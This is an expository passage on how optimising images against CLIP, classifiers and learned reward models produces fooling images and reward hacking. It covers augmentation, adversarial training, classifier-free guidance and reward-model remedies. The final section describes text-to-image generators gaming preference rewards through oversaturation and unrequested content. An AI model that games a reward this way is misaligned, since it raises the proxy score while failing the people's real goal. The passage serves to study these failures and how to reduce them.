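$$s_{\text{Aug}}(x,c)=\mathbb{E}_{x'\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)}\left[s(x',c)\right]$$

Each copy $x'$ comes from a random mixture $\pi$ of colour changes, shifts, resizing and blanked-out areas. With this score, the search turned the dog into a white cat. The plain CLIP score rose by a similar amount in both searches, so that score alone could not distinguish the cat from the recoloured dog.

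Averaging helps because it weakens patterns that raise the score only in one exact position. If a pattern of pixels adds 0.2 to the score in one position and nothing in 99 others, it adds only 0.002 on average, whereas a cat adds roughly the same amount wherever it is. The gradient of the average score is the average of the copies' gradients, so the parts that point in unrelated directions from copy to copy mostly cancel. With 32 copies, those parts shrink to about 18% of their size ($1/\sqrt{32}$), while the parts that all the copies share keep their full size.

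Averaging therefore removes fragile solutions such as the SPOOK images, which lost their scores when cropped. It is much less effective against repeated motifs, which survive shifting and resizing about as well as a picture of a cat does. The 2015 searches averaged AlexNet's confidence over ten crops and still found CPPN patterns that scored above 99%.

Ganz and Elad measured the effect of augmentation on CLIPDraw. They made drawings for 100 prompts and checked how often two other CLIP models matched a drawing to its own prompt. Without augmentation, the rates were 2% and 1%, about what guessing would give. With augmentation, they were 31% and 70%. The scores that unaugmented drawings got from the model used in the search therefore did not carry over to the other two models. The test did not measure what people saw in the drawings.

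Liu and colleagues compare CLIP with AugCLIP only by showing pictures. They measure the complete FuseDream system against other generators on 30,000 captions from MS COCO. For each image, a model that matches images to captions had to pick the right caption out of 100. They ran this test with CLIP and with an older matching model that several text-to-image generators, including DM-GAN, had used in their training.

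| Images | Right caption, CLIP | Right caption, older matcher |
|---|---|---|
| Real photographs | 82.84% | 68.58% |
| DM-GAN | 65.45% | 91.87% |
| BigSleep | 91.89% | 28.75% |
| FuseDream | 96.43% | 65.56% |

Every generator beat real photographs on the matcher it had been optimised for, but not on the other. BigSleep's gap is the most suspicious, because CLIP matched its images to their captions more often than it did real photographs, while the older matcher got fewer than a third right. That is still far above the 1% expected from guessing, so the images showed some of what their captions described. FuseDream nearly equalled real photographs on the older matcher, which is good evidence that its images fit their captions better than BigSleep's.

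Augmentation was only part of the reason for that. FuseDream also tried 10,000 random starting codes, kept the best few and searched among mixtures of them, which makes it easier to escape a poor starting picture like the dog.

### Retraining the scorer

Averaging changes how a search uses the network. One can also change the network itself. In adversarial training, each training image $x$ with label $y$ is first altered by the small change $\delta$ that hurts the network most, and the network then learns from the altered version:

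$$\min_\theta\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\max_{\lVert\delta\rVert\le\epsilon}\mathcal{L}(x+\delta,y;\theta)\right]$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the network's weights and $\mathcal{L}$ for its loss. If the network were linear with weights $w$, the worst change of length $\epsilon$ would lower the score by $\epsilon\lVert w\rVert$. Training therefore favours shorter weight vectors, which reduce the gain from combining thousands of tiny changes. If $\lVert w\rVert$ falls to a tenth, a search has to move the image ten times as far for the same rise in score. Such a change is more likely to be visible. Experiments have found that it often looks like something too, which is surprising because the formula doesn't imply it.

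Santurkar, Tsipras and colleagues (2019), in *Image Synthesis with a Single (Robust) Classifier*, made pictures of ImageNet classes with an adversarially trained ResNet-50 and no generator. For each class, they fitted a Gaussian distribution to its photographs, drew a blurry random starting image $x_0$ from it, and raised the class score while keeping the image within a set distance of $x_0$. Their randomly chosen samples are recognisable, with fur, feathers and faces in plausible places.

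Two automatic measures give conflicting results on the quality of these pictures. Inception Score rises when an Inception classifier labels each picture confidently and the labels are varied. Fréchet Inception Distance (FID) compares the network's features for the set of generated pictures with those for a set of real ones, and lower is better. The pictures had a higher Inception Score than BigGAN's (259.0 against 233.1) but a much worse FID (36.0 against 7.4). Santurkar and colleagues explain that their samples are "essentially adversarial examples", which often make other classifiers more confident too, and that greater confidence raises Inception Score. A fooling image that also fooled Inception would raise the score in the same way.

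Making the classifier robust also lowered its accuracy. It labelled only 45% of photographs correctly, though it had evidently learned enough about 1,000 classes to generate images of them.

Ganz and Elad did the same for captions. They fine-tuned CLIP's image encoder on altered images and left its text encoder unchanged. They kept the alterations very small, equivalent to about one brightness level per colour value, because they wanted useful gradients rather than a secure network and feared that stronger training would damage what CLIP had learned. They call the result CLIPAG.

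When the retrained CLIPAG replaced CLIP in CLIPDraw without augmentation (averaging over altered copies), the two other CLIP models matched 19% and 32% of drawings to their prompts, up from 2% and 1%. Augmentation with the original CLIP did better, at 31% and 70%, and CLIPAG with augmentation did best, at 52% and 72%.

Another method using CLIPAG searches over pixels instead of curves. It starts from a rough low-resolution picture chosen to suit the text, then adjusts the pixels using CLIPAG's gradient on randomly altered copies of the picture. On 30,000 MS COCO captions, the images averaged a CLIPScore (the cosine times 100) of 34.7, higher than the 33.2 of CogView, a generator with 4 billion parameters. Their FID was 42.3, far worse than CogView's 27.1.

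Ganz and Elad suggest that the FID is poor because CLIPAG tends to produce colourful, artistic pictures, which differ from MS COCO's photographs. That may be right, but the good CLIPScore is weak evidence in CLIPAG's favour, because the search was raising a closely related score. *Text-to-Image Generation Via Energy-Based CLIP* (2024) describes CLIPAG's images as good-looking but often unrealistic. It also takes the need for augmentation as a sign that the gradients alone still carry too little information.

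### Describing an image at many resolutions

Fort and Whitaker (2025), in *Direct Ascent Synthesis*, left CLIP as it was and changed how the search describes an image. Instead of one grid of pixels, their search adjusts a stack of grids $P_r$, from a single pixel up to 224 by 224, stretches them all to full size and adds them up:

$$x=\frac12+\frac12\tanh\left(\sum_r \text{resize}_{224}(P_r)\right)$$

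The $\tanh$ keeps every value in the permitted range. The search follows the gradient for all the grids at once.

The effect is easiest to see on the 7 by 7 grid, where each value controls a block of 32 by 32 pixels, or 1,024 in all. (This assumes that resizing repeats each value, and ignores the $\tanh$.) Suppose brightening any pixel in the block would raise the score at the same rate $g$. The gradient for the coarse value is then $1{,}024g$, so one update to it brightens each pixel in the block 1,024 times as much as an update with the same step size on the finest grid. If brightening half the pixels would raise the score and brightening the other half would lower it at the same rate, the coarse gradient is zero. Large, smooth changes therefore grow much faster than fine static.

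This only changes which images the search is likely to reach first. It doesn't rule any out, because the finest grid alone can represent every picture, including every fooling image that a plain pixel search would find.

Fort and Whitaker combined the stack of grids with augmentation, meaning random shifts of up to 56 pixels and added noise, and averaged over three CLIP models. In their published comparison, a plain pixel search gave the usual noise-like patterns. Using augmentation and several models gave some structure but not a coherent picture. The search gave a recognisable scene, after 100 steps, only when it also used the grids. They found that one CLIP model was enough, but that the grids and the augmentation were both needed.

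The search could still raise the CLIP score through shortcuts. It tended to write the prompt into the picture as text, so Fort and Whitaker subtracted a fraction of the score for the phrase "Optical Character Recognition". They did the same with "multiple exposure" to stop the search from stacking several copies of a subject on top of one another.

They argue that adversarial patterns may be a symptom of searches that ignore the structure of natural images, rather than a basic limitation of recognisers. The claim about searches is well supported. CLIP gave high scores both to their volcanoes and to the meaningless images that Freiberger and colleagues found by plain gradient ascent, so the search determined which kind of image was produced.

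The network is also part of the problem, since CLIP still scores the meaningless images highly. Ganz and Elad ran the reverse experiment, keeping CLIPDraw's search and changing only the network, and the drawings improved. Fort and Whitaker also report that some CLIP models were particularly bad at generating images, for no obvious reason. Producing a fooling image requires both a network that scores it highly and a search that finds it, so fixing either one is enough when the goal is to generate pictures. Rejecting fooling images made by other people depends on fixing the network, because an attacker can still use the search that finds them.

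The evidence for Direct Ascent Synthesis consists mostly of example images. The only measurement of realism is the images' power spectrum, which falls off as $1/f^2$, as it does in photographs, but smoothed noise can have that spectrum too. Fort and Whitaker acknowledge that quality varies between runs and prompts, and that they have no complete theory of why the method works.

### Guiding a diffusion model

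Diffusion models brought back the combination of a realism term and a recogniser's gradient that PPGN had used. At each step, the model looks at a noisy image $x_t$ and predicts the noise in it, $\varepsilon_\theta(x_t,y)$, given a class or caption $y$. Dhariwal and Nichol proposed classifier guidance in *Diffusion Models Beat GANs on Image Synthesis* (2021). It adjusts the prediction with the gradient of a separate classifier:

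$$\tilde\varepsilon=\varepsilon_\theta(x_t,y)-w\,\sigma_t\,\nabla_{x_t}\log p(y\mid x_t)$$

where $\sigma_t$ is the amount of noise and $w$ the strength of the guidance. The images then come approximately from a distribution proportional to $p(x_t\mid y)\,p(y\mid x_t)^w$. In early experiments with a model that did not receive the label, Dhariwal and Nichol had to multiply the classifier's gradient by more than 1, which gave better but less varied pictures.

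Ho and Salimans (2022), in *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance*, pointed out that each step of classifier-guided sampling resembles a gradient-based attack on a classifier. Researchers judged the resulting images with FID and Inception Score, which also depend on a classifier. Guided images may therefore have scored well partly because they were adversarial.

Their alternative uses no classifier. By Bayes' rule, $\log p(y\mid x_t)$ equals $\log p(x_t\mid y)-\log p(x_t)$ plus a constant. A diffusion model's noise prediction approximates $-\sigma_t$ times the gradient of a log density, so the classifier term can be replaced by the difference between two predictions, one with the label and one without:

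$$\tilde\varepsilon=(1+w)\,\varepsilon_\theta(x_t,y)-w\,\varepsilon_\theta(x_t)$$

One network can make both predictions if it is sometimes trained without the label. The table gives some of Ho and Salimans's results for ImageNet pictures 128 pixels wide.

| Guidance strength $w$ | FID (lower is better) | Inception Score |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7.27 | 82.45 |
| 0.3 | 2.43 | 158.47 |
| 1 | 7.86 | 297.98 |
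| 4 | 21.53 | 421.03 |

The trade-off resembles that of classifier guidance, so a classifier's gradient isn't necessary for good scores. This doesn't prove that the earlier method got its scores without fooling the classifier, only that a method that doesn't fool it could match them. At the strongest setting, the Inception Score is well above the 331.9 that Santurkar and colleagues measured for real ImageNet photographs, even though nothing attacks the network used to compute it. The two measurements may not be exactly comparable. The pictures at high $w$ are less varied and have oversaturated colours.

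Ho and Salimans also argue that their steps cannot be an attack because the difference between two network outputs is not, in general, the gradient of any classifier. This is true but a rather formal defence, since errors in the two predictions could still produce an odd image. The textbook *Generative Models* (2026) gives a more convincing reason. A classifier can get the label right without using most of the image, whereas a model of $p(x_t\mid y)$ has to model the whole image.

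Nichol, Dhariwal and colleagues (2021) tested both kinds of guidance with captions in *GLIDE*, a text-to-image diffusion model with 3.5 billion parameters. One version followed the gradient of the match between image and caption in a CLIP model trained on noisy images, and the other used classifier-free guidance. CLIP guidance raised the score from a different, public CLIP model much more than classifier-free guidance did. The researchers suspected that it was finding adversarial examples for the public model too, so they showed people pairs of images and asked which looked more like a photograph and which fitted the caption better. They collected 1,000 comparisons for each question and converted them into Elo ratings, the system used in chess.

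| Guidance | Photorealism | Fit to caption |
|---|---|---|
| None | −88.6 | −106.2 |
| CLIP | −73.2 | 29.3 |
| Classifier-free | 82.7 | 110.9 |

A lead of $d$ points corresponds to winning $1/(1+10^{-d/400})$ of comparisons. People would therefore prefer classifier-free guidance to CLIP guidance about 71% of the time for photorealism and 62% for matching the caption, the opposite of what the CLIP score implied. CLIP guidance would still beat no guidance on matching the caption about 69% of the time, so the improvement was real but smaller than its CLIP score suggested.

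People could see what was in these images and often thought they fitted the caption, so these were not fooling images. The diffusion model is probably the reason. As with PPGN, a model of realistic images can keep static out as long as the recogniser's term doesn't outweigh it. A small change can still get through if it raises the score and the diffusion model barely penalises it.

The scorer needs training suited to this job. An ordinary classifier or CLIP model has not been trained on the half-noisy images that it must score during generation, and Nichol and colleagues think that this is why public CLIP models guide less well than one trained on noise. *Understanding and Improving Training-free Loss-based Diffusion Guidance* (2024) claims to prove that guidance by an off-the-shelf network is more sensitive to adversarial gradients. *Enhancing Diffusion-Based Image Synthesis with Robust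 Classifier Guidance* (2022) applied adversarial training to the guiding classifier, on the grounds that an ordinary classifier's gradients produce meaningless changes.

### Training a generator on a learned reward

More recent work often uses a score to change the generator instead of a single image. The generator makes pictures for many prompts, a reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring pictures more likely. If $\pi_\phi$ is the generator with weights $\phi$, and $r(c,x)$ is the reward for image $x$ given prompt $c$, the aim is to maximise

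$$\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\pi_\phi(\cdot\mid c)}\left[r(c,x)\right]$$

In guidance, the diffusion model stays fixed and continues to steer the output towards realistic images. This objective has no term that favours realistic images, and training changes the weights that would otherwise steer the output towards them.

*Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning* (2026) defines reward hacking as improvement on an imperfect proxy that worsens performance on the real goal. The proxies, each of which covers only part of what makes a good picture, include HPS and PickScore, which predict what people will prefer, and object detectors, which check whether the image contains the objects in the prompt.

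*Pref-GRPO* (2025) trained a generator on HPSv2, a version of HPS. The reward rose throughout, but at around step 160 the pictures became severely oversaturated. Training on another reward model, UnifiedReward, also went wrong, but later.

The paper blames a step in GRPO, a common training algorithm. For each prompt, GRPO makes a group of images and converts their rewards $r_i$ into

$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}$$

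Images with a positive $A_i$ become more likely. Rewards of 0.280, 0.281, 0.282 and 0.283 give −1.34, −0.45, 0.45 and 1.34, the same values as rewards of 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4. When all the pictures in a group are about equally good, meaningless differences therefore affect training as strongly as real ones. HPSv2's rewards varied less within a group than UnifiedReward's, which is consistent with the earlier collapse.

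The proposed remedy is to compare the images in pairs and reward each one for the share of comparisons it wins, instead of its absolute score. Training was then much more stable, including in a variant that derived the wins from ordinary scores. The explanation doesn't easily account for the variant's stability, because a lead of 0.001 still counts as a full win. In the example, the win rates would be 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1, and the formula would turn them into the same four numbers as before. Perhaps the benefit comes from limiting outliers instead. In a group of 25, the formula gives 4.9 to one image far ahead of 24 equal ones, but with evenly spaced win rates no image can get more than about 1.7.

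Reward hacking can also leave a picture attractive but wrong. *AutoRubric-T2I* (2026) shows an example in which a generator trained on HPSv3 was given a prompt for a conical chef's hat hidden behind a round snowball. The generator added a person who wasn't in the prompt, and the picture still got a high score. The paper attributes this to combining looks, objects and layout in a single number, which lets an appealing human figure make up for ignoring the prompt. It proposes scoring each picture against explicit written rules.

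*Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models by Composing Preference and Rubric Rewards* (2026) combines several remedies. It has one reward for general appeal, one for including what the prompt requested, one for leaving out unwanted additions, and a penalty for known kinds of reward hacking. The appeal reward comes partly from a model trained on around 5 million pairs of images on which people had voted. This is a Bradley–Terry model, which gives each image a number $r$ and predicts that image $a$ will beat image $b$ with probability

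$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_a-r_b)}}$$

Only the difference matters, so the votes say nothing about how high a score should be allowed to go.

While training the reward model, the researchers randomly changed each image's brightness, contrast and saturation and added noise, but kept the votes the same. This should teach the model not to rely on small differences in these properties, including saturation, which became excessive in the HPSv2 experiment. FuseDream uses a similar idea but applies the random changes during the search rather than while training the scorer.

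The failures in these studies are weaker evidence about people than GLIDE's. The step-160 collapse and the unrequested person are visible in the pictures, whereas GLIDE had 1,000 human comparisons per question to set against its score. These failures are also not fooling images in the strict sense, because the oversaturated street and the person beside the snowball are still recognisable.

Training on a reward could in principle go further. The voters had seen only pictures from more than 100 text-to-image models, so their votes provide no information about how to score static or meaningless patterns. The penalty for reward hacking covers only behaviour that the researchers had already observed. The extra class for fooling images had the same weakness in 2015.
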